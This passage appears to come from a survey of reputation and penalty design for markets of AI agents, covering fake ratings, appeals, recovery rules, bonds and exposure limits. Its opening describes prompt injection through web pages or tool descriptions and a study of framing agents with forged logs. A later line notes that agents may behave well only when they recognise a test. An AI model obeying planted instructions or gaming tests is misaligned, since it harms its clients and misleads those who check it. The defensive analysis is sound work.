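An outsider can also make an honest agent do harm by planting instructions in a web page or a tool description that the agent reads. The harmful action then appears in the log with the agent's own valid signature. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents among agents, proposes labelling the source of every piece of text an agent receives. A separate recorder assigns the labels, so the agent can't alter them. An operator could then show that the instruction came from somebody else's page.

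Buyers still have good reason to avoid an agent so easily fooled. It seems fair to count the incident against the quality record of that version of the agent, whose weakness the operator can fix, but not against the operator's misconduct record. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether the developers who gave an agent unrestricted access to a computer should share the blame.

Du and Chen describe a subtler way to frame an agent. An attacker issues a harmful command only when a message from the victim is present, and cites that message as the reason. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the victim is one of its causes. In 600 simulated incidents, the victim was fully involved in the harm every time, but Audita never found it culpable because it had broken no duty. This protection also depends on signed records. When Du and Chen removed the signatures and forged log entries,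 they framed an innocent agent in all 450 tests. These results assume that nobody steals an agent's signing key and that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel.

### Hostile ratings

Competitors do post false negative reviews when it is easy. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anybody could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. Hotels with close competitors had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than their Expedia reviews would predict, as one would expect if hotels attack their neighbours. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, about 30 of them with one or two stars. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that a hotel next to an independent one with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

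They inferred this from differences between the two sites and could not identify which reviews were fake. But the pattern fits the incentives. A large chain risks its whole brand if it gets caught, while a small owner has less to lose. An operator with one little-known agent has even less to lose, and on the cheaper blockchains a false rating costs under a cent.

Dellarocas (2000) considered buyers who conspire to rate sellers unfairly and sellers who serve some buyers worse than others, in *Mechanisms for Coping with Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*. One defence from Dellarocas's work that year is *controlled anonymity*. The market operator knows every trader's identity but shows traders only one another's scores, so an attacker can't single out a competitor. If 100 agents offer the same service and the market assigns jobs at random, an attacker who wants to give one of them three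 zeros has to make about 300 purchases. At $100 each, that costs $30,000, instead of the $300 it would cost to target the agent directly.

Hiding identities also prevents honest buyers from returning to a supplier they like, and an agent may still be recognisable from its style or payment address. ERC-8004 can't offer this protection because its records are public by design.

Dellarocas's other defence, *cluster filtering*, splits the ratings into a high group and a low group and discards the group that looks unfair. Dellarocas used it against inflated ratings, but it is riskier against bad-mouthing, because five zeros among 50 ratings could come from a hostile competitor or from five customers the agent cheated.

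For standard goods, other buyers can help to tell false complaints from valid ones. If 45 buyers received the same file as the five who complained, and the file passes the stated test, the complaints are probably false. Custom work has no other buyers to compare, so the market has to check the raters, for instance whether they also buy from other agents or all appeared on the same day.

Marcianò points out in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures* that EigenTrust lowers honest agents' scores as a side effect of penalising colluders. Marcianò's alternative treats two agents as colluders only if they trust each other highly and about equally, and the rest of the market trusts them little. In an example with 12 agents, three honest agents meet the first two conditions but are not treated as colluders, because the other agents trust them too.

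The example is small, and Marcianò chose the thresholds to suit it. Two honest specialists who work mainly with each other could still meet all three conditions. Using the result to decide whose ratings to check would be safer than suspending anyone because of it.

### Complaints, replies and appeals

A complaint is easiest to judge when it comes with evidence. The buyer can attach the signed order, the file it received and the test that the file failed, and the market can rerun the test with almost no effort. A complaint without evidence should carry little weight until somebody confirms it.

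The accused agent also needs a chance to answer. ERC-8004 allows this by letting anyone reply to a rating, though readers have to check who wrote each reply. A rating that an independent reviewer finds false still stands unless the rater revokes it. Buyers would have to consult a separate list of overturned complaints and exclude them when calculating the score.

Instead of suspending an agent at once, a market could use CUSUM with its limit lowered to 40 to trigger a check of the agent's recent work, and restrict the agent to small jobs until the check is done. A cheating agent reaches 40 after about 37 tasks on average, and an honest one about once every 1,000 tasks. If the check wrongly fails 5% of the honest agents it examines, an honest agent faces suspension about once every 20,000 tasks. This works only if the check is independent of the original reports, so neither the checker nor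 anyone who hears appeals should rely on the same language model as the buyers.

The main objection to appeals is that cheats will flood them, since software can write a plausible appeal for every penalty. A deposit that is refunded only if the appeal succeeds would discourage this. In the example market, a 20-period suspension costs an established agent 18 periods' profit. Suppose reviewers decide immediately and are right 90% of the time. A cheating agent that appeals then expects to gain 1.8 periods' profit and lose 90% of the deposit, so any deposit above two periods' profit makes the appeal unprofitable. An honest agent expects to gain 16.2 periods' profit and lose only 10% of the deposit. A deposit could therefore deter cheats without deterring honest agents even if reviewers were considerably less reliable.

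The cost of review is harder to avoid. An agent that sells 50 one-cent files per period takes in $10 over 20 periods, which wouldn't pay for an hour of an expert's time. Appeals over such small sums have to be automated, and human reviewers can hear only cases that involve a lot of money or many similar complaints.

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how often penalties are wrong. The three-failure rule suspended 75 honest agents and 44 cheats. If 25 of the honest agents appeal and none of the cheats do, about 90% of appeals succeed. If all the cheats appeal as well, the share drops to 39%, although the suspensions are the same. Many unfounded appeals can therefore make a bad rule look better. To estimate the error rate, the market has to review a random sample of all penalties, including those that nobody appealed.

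Random checks can also deter false complaints that are too small to investigate individually. Suppose a hostile operator files 300 of them and the market examines one complaint in 100. The chance that it examines at least one of them is about 95%. If a proven lie cancels all of that operator's complaints, the whole campaign will probably fail. An honest buyer with five complaints has only about a 5% chance of being checked, and little to fear from it. But if the 300 complaints come from accounts that the market can't link to one operator, proving that one is false cancels only that complaint.

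## Recovery: the way back after a penalty

Even with good tests and fair appeals, a market will sometimes suspend honest agents. It will also suspend agents that deserve it but whose faults are repaired before they return. Both need a way to regain their standing, and the rule for doing so must meet two conditions. First, operators must not gain from misconduct, even if they count on recovering afterwards. Second, keeping the penalised identity must be at least as good for the operator as returning as a newcomer, or the operator will whitewash.

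### Both conditions in the example market

Suppose the market suspends an agent for 20 periods whenever it reaches the failure limit, then restores it to full standing and resets its failure count to zero.

Let V be the value of an established honest agent and p the chance that bad luck takes it to the limit in a given period. The agent earns 1 now. In the next period it either carries on, and is worth V, or starts a suspension, and is worth 0.99²⁰ × V, or about 0.818V. Therefore

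V = 1 + 0.99 × [(1 − p)V + p × 0.818V],

which gives

V = 1/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.182p).

With no false penalties, p is zero and V is 100. A limit of three failures reduces V to about 41, and a limit of five reduces it to about 95.

Now suppose the operator considers cheating for one period. This brings in an extra profit of g but raises the chance of suspension from p to q. A suspension costs 0.182V, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

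g ≤ 0.99 × (q − p) × 0.182V.

| | Limit of three failures | Limit of five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of suspending an honest agent (p) | 7.8% | 0.32% |
| Chance of suspending a cheating agent (q) | 89% | 57% |
| Value of an honest agent (V) | 41 | 95 |
| Cost of one suspension | 7.5 | 17.2 |
| Largest one-period gain deterred | 6.0 | 9.6 |

If cheating for one period doesn't pay, cheating for several doesn't either, because the operator faces the same choice at the start of each.

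A newcomer owes 30 periods of dues and is worth 0.740V, less than the 0.818V of a suspended agent, so the operator keeps the old name under either limit. False penalties reduce both values in the same proportion, so the longest suspension an operator will wait out is still 30 periods if new names are free.

### Why the laxer limit deters more

The limit of five failures misses many more cheats than the limit of three, yet it deters larger frauds. A suspension deters fraud by taking away future profit, and under the limit of three, false suspensions already take more than half of that profit. An operator whose agent will spend much of its time suspended even if it behaves well has little left to lose. Moving from three failures to five reduces q − p by about 30% but more than doubles the profit that a suspension takes away.

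This advantage depends on how long suspensions last.

| Length of suspension | Honest agent's value, limit of three | Largest gain deterred, limit of three | Honest agent's value, limit of five | Largest gain deterred, limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 81 | 1.9 | 99 | 1.6 |
| 6 periods | 69 | 3.2 | 98 | 3.2 |
| 20 periods | 41 | 6.0 | 95 | 9.6 |
| 30 periods | 33 | 6.9 | 92 | 13.5 |

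For suspensions shorter than six periods, the strict limit deters more, because honest agents lose little from mistakes. Beyond that, making the strict rule harsher soon stops being useful. Lengthening the suspension from 20 to 30 periods deters barely any more cheating, and honest agents lose another fifth of their value.

The strict limit is also better if honest agents hardly ever fail. If they failed 0.5% of their tasks instead of 2%, they would reach three failures in only 0.2% of periods. A 20-period suspension would then deter gains of up to 15.4 with the limit of three and 10.3 with the limit of five. A market should therefore set the limit for each type of work based on how reliable honest agents are at it.

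### Forgiveness when mistakes look like misconduct

If a rule deters everyone from cheating, every agent it suspends is honest. The market must still enforce the suspensions, because operators who expected them to be waived could cheat without penalty.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The members of a cartel can see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price may mean that somebody cheated or only that demand was weak. In the model, a low price sets off a period of fierce competition, after which the firms go back to colluding. This punishment can be temporary as long as it lowers profits enough to deter cheating. Nobody cheats in the model, but price wars still break out whenever demand falls far enough.

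In the example market, the cost of temporary punishment has a simple form. If suspensions are just long enough to deter a gain of g, an honest agent loses on average

g × p/(q − p)

per period. Deterring a gain of 5 takes about 48% of an honest agent's profit with the limit of three and about 3% with the limit of five. The market can choose between rare long suspensions and frequent short ones, but it can reduce this cost only by using a test that separates honest agents from cheats more accurately.

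*Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) studied a similar problem on eBay-like sites that publish totals of a seller's recent positive and negative ratings. Summarising more ratings, or publishing the full history, did not make the market more efficient. The version published in 2005, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, assumes that everyone knows each seller's costs and ability. Buyers then learn nothing from old ratings, which matter only as a threat to sellers. This is a reason to forgive old failures once the penalty is over, but a weaker one for agents, because buyers don't know their ability. To deal with free name changes, Dellarocas proposed starting newcomers with the worst possible profile, so that a penalised seller gains nothing from a new name.

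Forgiveness can also come from the trading partner. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one defects by mistake. The other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating until another mistake breaks the cycle. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared two remedies. A *generous* player lets some defections pass. A *contrite* player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to mistakes, while contrition restored cooperation faster among players who had. In an agent market, a higher failure limit is a form of generosity, and an agent that refunds a faulty job without waiting for a ruling is contrite. But an agent can be contrite only if it knows the mistake was its own, which is often unclear when several agents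 share a job.

### How people forgive in experiments

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. After each round, the same pair played again with probability 7/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. The table covers the games in which cooperation was most valuable, where cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the player.

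| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were cooperative | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Players who kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Players who resumed cooperating right after a round of punishment | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Players were much more patient when a defection might have been an accident, and patient strategies earned more points. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how much each would earn against the rest. When one move in eight was reversed, the best strategy in use was to defect only after two defections in a row, which earned 29.7 points per game. Defecting forever after one defection earned 24.0, and always defecting earned 21.0. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* reports that a later replication succeeded.

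Lenient players could be exploited. A player who defected in the first round and then became lenient would have earned 0.2% more than the best strategy in use, though nobody seems to have tried it. If everyone waited for two defections in a row before punishing, a player could profit by alternating between defecting and cooperating. When the benefit of cooperation was only 1.5 times its cost, always defecting earned the most.

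These players dealt with one partner at a time and knew the error rate. Designers of a market of strangers have to build the patience into its scoring rule, and operators can study that rule and look for the equivalent of alternating moves.

### What happens when lenders forget

Consumer credit offers evidence from real markets. US credit bureaus must stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years and most other bad entries after seven. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed 44,353 people who had a bankruptcy on their credit reports in July 1994, and 20,000 who did not, until September 1997. The law fixes the date of removal, so a sudden change in the tenth year is unlikely to reflect a change in the person.

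The effect was large for people whose records were otherwise good. Those between the 40th and 50th percentiles of credit scores moved up 19 percentile points, and those between the 33rd and 50th gained about $1,800 in credit card limits. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, because the bankruptcy was only one of many bad signs.

The gain in scores did not last. By September 1997, people whose bankruptcy entry had been removed by April 1996 had scores about 8 points lower than their original scores predicted. They owed about $8,200 more than predicted and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concluded that lenders had given them too much credit. The data cover at most about three years after removal and can't show whether the prospect of a clean record had made people more careful before the entry was removed.

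Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, argue that erasing defaults from borrowers' records may be worthwhile. In their model, some entrepreneurs always succeed, and others succeed more often if they make an effort that is a burden to them. Lenders cut off anyone who defaults. Erasing the default makes failure less painful, which reduces effort beforehand. But it also lets the borrower return with a good reputation to protect and a lower interest rate, which increases effort afterwards. The benefit can outweigh the harm when the burden of effort is not too heavy and risky borrowers are not too common. Never reporting defaults is best only in extreme cases.

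A new name can have a similar effect. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Incentives and reputation when names can be replaced*, found that being able to change names generally weakens a firm's incentives, but may be the only way out of a trap in which the firm has stopped trying. A recovery rule offers another way out while keeping the record.

### Why a bad record should eventually lapse

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, give a different reason for forgetting old records. Sellers in their model switch between good and bad quality at random. Suppose half of them are good at any time, a good product is worth 1.8 to the buyer, a bad one nothing, and either costs 1 to supply. A seller who has just delivered a bad product may since have become good, but the chance never rises above one half. Its next product is therefore worth at most 0.9 on average, so no buyer will pay enough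 to cover the cost of supplying it. If the market keeps all records forever, every good seller eventually has a bad spell, gets a negative record and never sells again, so trade dies out.

Some buyer has to try these sellers again, but that buyer bears the risk while everyone else learns from the result. Deleting old records solves this by mixing past offenders with other sellers who have no record. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that negative records should last a long time, though not forever, and positive records only briefly. Long negative records keep most bad sellers out of the unrated group, and short positive ones return good sellers to it, so buyers are willing to risk buying from an unrated seller.

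Elul and Gottardi recommend the reverse, erasing failures while keeping successes. They study borrowers who never change type and have to be motivated to make an effort. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's sellers do change, so the difficulty is finding out who is good now. An agent whose operator keeps replacing the model is closer to these sellers. That supports letting a failure in quality expire, but only after a long time unless better evidence arrives sooner.

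Forgetting past offenses can also harm people with clean records. In 2017, US credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that card limits rose by 6% for people who lost such a record. Among people who never had one, credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common. Honest new agents could be harmed in a similar way if the market could not distinguish them from past offenders. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) estimates that removing bankruptcy entries helps former bankrupts substantially, at a modest overall cost.

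The credit evidence applies only partly to agents. Borrowers can't easily change their names, and most lenders see only what the bureau shows them. Elul and Gottardi point out that no lender would choose to ignore a default, so a government has to impose the rule. But buyers on ERC-8004 can still look up any failure that a score has dropped.

### Waiting, good conduct, retesting and compensation

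Waiting out a suspension is the simplest way back. This rule is easy to run and penalizes misconduct, but an agent that still fails 10% of its tasks returns just as an honest one does. Under the limit of five, it then fails about nine more customers before its next suspension. Suspended agents also do no useful work while they wait.

A market can instead require good conduct. Suppose a penalised agent regains full standing once it completes a trial of 50 small jobs with no more than two failures, and has to start the trial again if it fails more. An honest agent passes 92% of the time and needs about 1.1 trials on average. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks passes 11% of the time and needs about nine trials, during which it fails around 45 customers. The trial works well against incompetent agents, but a deliberate cheat can behave until it is over.

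The trial is also too short to deter much by itself. Even if the agent earned nothing during the 50 jobs, it would lose about one period's profit, compared with 17 periods' profit under a 20-period suspension. A market therefore needs a fixed penalty as well as a trial to get both deterrence and evidence of improvement.

Independent retesting produces the evidence without putting customers at risk. A tester gives the agent jobs with known answers, including some like those it failed. If the test has 100 jobs and allows at most five failures, 98% of honest agents pass, compared with only 6% of agents that fail 10% of their tasks. Retesting also deals with the problem in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, because no buyer has to risk trying the agent again. An operator who has replaced a faulty model could request the test at once instead of waiting for old failures to fade.

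Retesting is practical where software can check the answers, but repeating expert-reviewed audits could cost more than a small operator earns. The tester has to keep the jobs secret and disguise them as ordinary work, since an agent that recognises a test can behave well only during the test. A pass shows that an agent can do the work, but gives little evidence of whether its operator will cheat when the stakes are higher.

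The last option is to compensate the victim. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 that holds a client's payment in escrow until an evaluator releases or refunds it. A refund repairs some of the harm, but it is too weak to be the only penalty. If buyers detect half of all frauds and a cheat repays only those, it keeps the proceeds of the other half. A bad dataset may also cost the buyer much more than its price.

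Compensation can replace part of a suspension. Under the limit of five, an agent that pays 5 in compensation could serve about 14 periods instead of 20 and lose the same amount overall. Compensation should require a verified failure, because buyers who could get money just by complaining would have a reason to complain about good work. It should shorten the suspension but leave the negative rating in place. Otherwise sellers could pay buyers to withdraw negative ratings, much as eBay sellers once bargained with buyers to withdraw them.

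For most quality failures, a sensible combination would be a refund, a short fixed suspension and a retest. Small trial jobs could replace the retest where nobody can run a good test. Deliberate misconduct needs a longer suspension, because a dishonest operator can pass the test.

### Graded penalties and probation

A second suspension is much stronger evidence of cheating than a first. In the earlier market of 950 honest agents and 50 cheats, the limit of three suspends 75 honest agents and 44 cheats in the first period, so only 37% of those suspended are cheats. If all of them return and work for another period, the rule suspends about 6 of the honest agents and 39 of the cheats again, so 87% of those suspended twice are cheats. It therefore makes sense to treat a first suspension lightly and a second one severely.

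Suppose the limit is five failures, a first suspension lasts 5 periods and a repeat suspension lasts 28, and an agent's record is cleared after 20 working periods without a suspension. An honest agent is then worth about 98 instead of 95. The rule deters repeat offences that gain up to about 13, but it deters first offences only up to a gain of about 3.3, compared with 9.6 when every suspension lasts 20 periods. Graded penalties therefore suit faults that are often accidental and bring in little. If they were used for more profitable faults, an operator could commit one lightly punished fraud each time the record was cleared.

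The penalty here can last at most 28 periods, because an agent with a mark on its record is worth slightly less than a newcomer that has paid its dues. At 29 periods, the operator would gain more by whitewashing than by serving the penalty.

*Probation* lets a penalised agent work on poorer terms instead of sitting idle. About 45 periods at half profit cost an agent as much as 20 periods at no profit. If the other half goes to customers as lower prices, they receive money that would be lost if the agent sat idle. This holds even when the agent did nothing wrong.

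But an agent at the start of probation has little to lose. Its current identity is worth about 77, and it can switch to a new one worth about 70, so a penalty can take away at most about 7. With a 57% chance of detection, that deters only cheating that gains less than about 4. The agent's jobs should therefore be small at first and grow as it nears full standing. They should also resemble its normal work, because a hundred successful one-cent sales are poor evidence that an agent can be trusted with an audit.

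### Faults that should never expire

Some misconduct, such as stealing a client's funds, forging test results or knowingly selling fabricated data, is stronger evidence about the operator than about a version of the software. The market should keep findings of such misconduct on the operator's record permanently, because replacing the model doesn't fix a dishonest operator, and if the findings expired on a fixed date, the operator could wait until then to commit another large fraud.

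A permanent penalty is useful only if the operator can't take a new name, and it is dangerous to impose automatically. If every suspension were permanent and nobody could get a new name, an honest agent would be worth about 76 under the limit of five and only about 11 under the limit of three. Imposing a permanent penalty therefore requires strong evidence, a hearing and a reviewer who did not rely on the original complaint.

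A market can keep a finding on record permanently and still let the operator return. The company may have new owners, or may have repaid its victims and worked honestly for years. The market could let it apply for a review and return to small jobs while buyers can still see what happened.

### When the penalty was a mistake

If an agent proves its innocence, the market should lift the suspension at once, without probation or a retest, and recalculate everything that depended on the mistaken entry.

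Adding a good rating doesn't fully undo a false one. Suppose the zero rating that lowered an agent's score from 0.95 to 0.855 under the update rule of Gatta and colleagues was false. Five perfect ratings then raise the score to 0.914, and a sixth, added as compensation, would bring it to 0.923. If the market instead removes the false rating and replays the other five, the score is 0.970. The market can't make this correction from the current score alone, so it has to store the individual ratings.

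The correction also has to reach any other service that copied the score, and the operator's other agents if they shared the penalty. If penalties are graded, the cancelled suspension must not count as a first offence. Lost work is harder to restore. An agent wrongly suspended for five periods has lost almost five periods' profit and the ratings it would have earned. The market could recover some of the lost profit from anyone who knowingly filed a false complaint, and pay the rest itself when the error was its own.

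## Cashing in a good score: bonds and limits on exposure

So far, every agent in the example market could gain the same amount by cheating. In practice, customers entrust more to an agent with a better record. An agent that buys supplies for clients might handle $100 per period at first and $10,000 a year later. Its operator then has a more valuable business to protect, but the agent can also steal a hundred times as much. A good score makes the agent safer only if the value of staying in business grows faster than the amount it can steal.

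### When a better record makes cheating more attractive

Gatta and colleagues built their model to study this conflict. It uses the following quantities, with example values from their numerical work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value that customers entrust to the agent per period, which rises with its score and the depth of its record | up to 1 |
| f | Honest fee per dollar entrusted | 0.06 |
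| θ | Share of the entrusted value that a cheat can take | 0.7 |
| C | Cost of starting again after cheating | 0.05 |
| b | Bond, as a share of v | 0 or 0.3 |
| a | Cost per period of tying up one dollar of bond | 0.03 |
| β | Discount factor | 0.95 or 0.90 |

Suppose scores move so slowly that an honest agent's volume hardly changes. The agent earns (f − ab)v per period, and that income is worth (f − ab)v/(1 − β) today. If it cheats, it gets (θ − b)v once, pays C and starts again as a newcomer. What it earns after that doesn't depend on how good its old record was. A better record therefore increases the temptation to cheat if

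(θ − b)(1 − β) > f − ab,

and reduces it if the left side is smaller.

| Discount factor | Bond | Gain from cheating per $100 entrusted | Value of staying honest per $100 entrusted | Effect of a better record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | $70 | $120 | Less temptation |
| 0.90 | none | $70 | $60 | More temptation |
| 0.90 | 30% | $40 | $51 | Less temptation |

Without a bond, the effect reverses at a discount factor of about 0.914. Gatta and colleagues link the discount factor to how often customers arrive, so an agent with few customers is more likely to fall below that point. An agent whose operator plans to close it soon is also more likely to fall below it.

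The condition shows only whether the temptation to cheat rises or falls. Whether cheating is profitable also depends on the reset cost and on how much business a newcomer gets. If a newcomer handles 1% of the maximum volume and β is 0.90, an agent without a bond gains by cheating once it handles more than about 45% of the maximum. A bond of about 8% of volume is enough to prevent this at any size. Without the prospect of future business, the bond would have to be about 61%, so reputation provides most of the deterrence in this example, although it is not enough on its own for agents above the 45% threshold.

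But if restarting were free (C = 0 in the same example), agents with less than about a third of the maximum volume would do better by cheating repeatedly, even with the 30% bond.

Gatta and colleagues checked the condition by solving the full model numerically. It was nearly exact when each update moved the score a thousandth of the way to the new rating. It was less accurate with larger updates, and temptation could then rise with reputation for some agents and fall for others.

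### Forced restarts and honest effort

How much an agent loses by cheating depends on how much of its record survives. Suppose an agent with a perfect score and a deep record robs its customers under its own name, and the market only averages a zero into its score with weight λ = 0.1. The score drops from 1 to 0.9, and the depth stays the same. In the numerical example, volume is the square root of the product of score and depth, so the agent loses only about 5% of its business. A forced restart would take away 99%. In the full solution, operators generally cheat in fewer situations if they have to restart.

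But real operators can choose between the two consequences, whereas the model imposes one. An operator will keep an old name that is worth more than a new one unless the market can shut it down. An operator that already has another well-rated agent doesn't really start again.

A second set of results concerns how hard an agent works if it never cheats. Its best level of effort falls as its score rises, because each further gain brings in less extra business. With a deep record, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 10% of the maximum volume, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds about 5%. The best level of effort rises with the depth of the record, because customers respond more to a score backed by plenty of evidence. An established agent with a middling score therefore has the most reason to improve, while one with a nearly perfect score can work less hard.

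Bonds reduce agents' effort by making business less profitable. At a capital cost of 3%, the 30% bond lowers the net fee from 6 cents per dollar to 5.1 cents, so winning more business is worth 15% less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that still prevents cheating. They also find that if capital costs more per period than 1 − β, a larger bond can make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business, though within the model's limits it never makes an honest agent cheat.

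### What the model leaves out

The model uses the average effect of ratings instead of individual ratings, so an honest agent never has bad luck and never loses its bond by mistake. At a discount factor of 0.90, if honest agents did lose the 30% bond and had to replace it in more than about 3.7% of periods, a better record would again increase the temptation to cheat, because honest business would be worth too little. The three-failure limit in the example market wrongly penalises 7.8% of honest agents per period, so it would be a bad rule for seizing bonds. The five-failure limit wrongly penalises 0.3%, so it would be safe in this respect.

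Bonds also deter less when cheating goes undetected. The five-failure limit catches only 57% of cheats in a given period. If the rest keep their bonds when they leave, the smallest bond that prevents a better record from making cheating more tempting rises from about 14% of volume to 42%.

The model also assumes that an agent can cheat for only one period before it has to restart. If buyers take two periods to notice, the operator can take $70 per $100 in each period, which is worth about $137 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. That exceeds the $120 from staying honest, so even this patient operator becomes more tempted to cheat as its reputation grows. Some thefts, such as quietly selling a client's data, could take much longer to discover.

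### What a bond costs an honest operator

In the example market, charging 19 for each name raises the largest penalty from 26 to 45 but lowers the value of an honest newcomer from 74 to 55. A refundable bond of 19 raises the penalty just as much, provided cheats always lose it. If the bond earns interest at the operator's discount rate, about 1% per period, the value of an honest newcomer stays at 74. A bond can avoid the trade-off between deterring cheats and welcoming newcomers, although newcomers still have to find the money.

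If the bond earns nothing and the operator never withdraws it, it costs exactly as much as the fee. Markets should therefore pay interest on bonds or accept assets that already earn it. They should also hold each bond until customers have had time to find faults, so that a cheat can't withdraw it before then.

If agents lost the bond of 19 under the three-failure limit, mistaken penalties would cost an honest agent about 1.5 per period on average, more than its profit of 1. Under the five-failure limit, the average loss would be about 0.06.

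Ethereum already uses bonds to police its validators, the computers that confirm transactions. Validators lose part of their deposit if they sign conflicting messages, and any computer can check whether messages conflict. The rule also penalises people who weren't attacking the network. On 10 September 2025 it penalised 40 validators, 39 of them in one cluster. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) attributed the penalties to errors in handling signing keys outside its own system. One validator lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*.

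Ethereum adds a second penalty for a fault, which grows with the total stake penalised in the 18 days before and after it. eth2book.info's *Part 2* explains that this punishes a one-off fault lightly and what may be a mass attack as heavily as possible. Agent markets should be wary of copying this rule, because thousands of honest agents may run on one model and fail on the same day, and they would then receive the harshest penalties.

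### Limiting what an agent can take

An exposure limit reduces the amount a cheat can steal, so it works even against an operator who doesn't care about the future. The right limit depends on how much the operator would lose by cheating. If an established agent in the example market can take 70% of what customers entrust to it, and its operator would lose 26 periods' profit by cheating, customers can safely entrust it with about 37 periods' profit in total. For an agent halfway through its dues, whose operator would lose 12 periods' profit, the limit is about 17. A newcomer's operator has almost nothing to lose, so the limit should be close to zero unless the newcomer posts a bond.

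*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes capping transaction value for low-trust agents, and warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A limit that rises with the number of completed jobs would reward this behavior. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) bases budget ceilings on certified tiers instead of customer ratings, but leaves enforcement details to later work.

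Individual limits can add up to a large total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a company that can tolerate only $250,000 of exposure in a day but has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. Checking orders one at a time let the total reach 2.4 times the company's limit. A shared ledger kept the total within the limit by adding up the exposure and refusing the order that would exceed it. An agent that sells creates the same problem, because a hundred buyers who each trust it with $50 can together lose $5,000.

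### AgentValve

AgentValve applies a shared limit to a whole market. It builds on maximum flow, and each link is an amount of money that one agent will risk on another. A payment works as follows:

1. The buyer finds one or more chains of trust to the seller with enough spare capacity for the full amount.
2. A smart contract checks the chains, pays the seller and reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it.
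3. If the buyer gives a positive rating, the contract releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, equal to the payment.
4. A neutral rating only releases the capacity. A negative one permanently removes it from every link in the chain.
5. If the buyer doesn't rate the seller by a deadline, the contract treats the rating as neutral.

The reservation makes an attacker's fake identities share the trust that honest agents place in them as a group. *AgentValve* proves that the amount honest buyers can lose at any one time never exceeds the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones, however many identities the attacker creates.

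A new seller can get its first link from a trusted starting point by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity it receives. An attacker has to pay $100 to get $100 of trust this way, but so does an honest beginner. At a 6% profit margin, the beginner needs about $1,700 of sales to earn the fee back.

Each dollar of well-rated sales then adds a dollar of trust. A patient cheat who delivers $10,000 of good work may be able to steal about $10,000 afterwards, so the system limits cashing in without preventing it. The guarantee also applies only to a single moment. New sales can restore trust that an earlier fraud used up, and if buyers don't notice a fault before the deadline, the seller can use the same capacity to cheat again.

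In the tests, AgentValve's limit stayed fixed as the attacker went from one fake identity to 10,000. Two simple policies, which based the spending limit on the number of positive ratings or the reported volume of business, allowed 10,000 times as much. The tests mainly confirm that the software follows the proof.

To measure how often AgentValve refuses honest payments, the test used payments between 1,055 owners of ERC-8004 agents from January to August 2026, and assumed that each payment had earned a positive rating. Only 1.8% of the possible buyer-seller pairs had any chain of trust between them. Of 100 requests between connected pairs, the network could not carry 44 under any rules. AgentValve approved 50 when it allowed chains of up to ten links and up to eight chains per payment. These were small payments of no more than about $12. Under the same rules, it approved nearly all requests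 in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, so the low approval rate may be mostly due to the market being young.

Dishonest buyers can also damage the network with false negative ratings, which reduce the capacity of the seller and of the agents in between, who had nothing to do with the job. For each dollar that attackers pay to honest sellers, they can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links in a chain. If the maximum is ten, that is $9, and refunds can make the attack cheaper. In the real network, removing the most important link disconnected 12% of the connected pairs. An attacker can also keep honest buyers from using capacity by reserving it, waiting for the deadline and reserving it again.

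Approving a payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, several times the price of a one-cent purchase. A seller of cheap data would have to group many purchases into one payment or use a cheaper blockchain.

### Escrow and insurance

Escrow withholds payment until someone approves the work, but Ramji and colleagues point out that evaluators' fees rule it out for one-cent purchases. Escrow also covers only the payment. An agent trading $100 of a client's savings might earn a $6 fee, and withholding that fee won't stop the agent from taking the $100.

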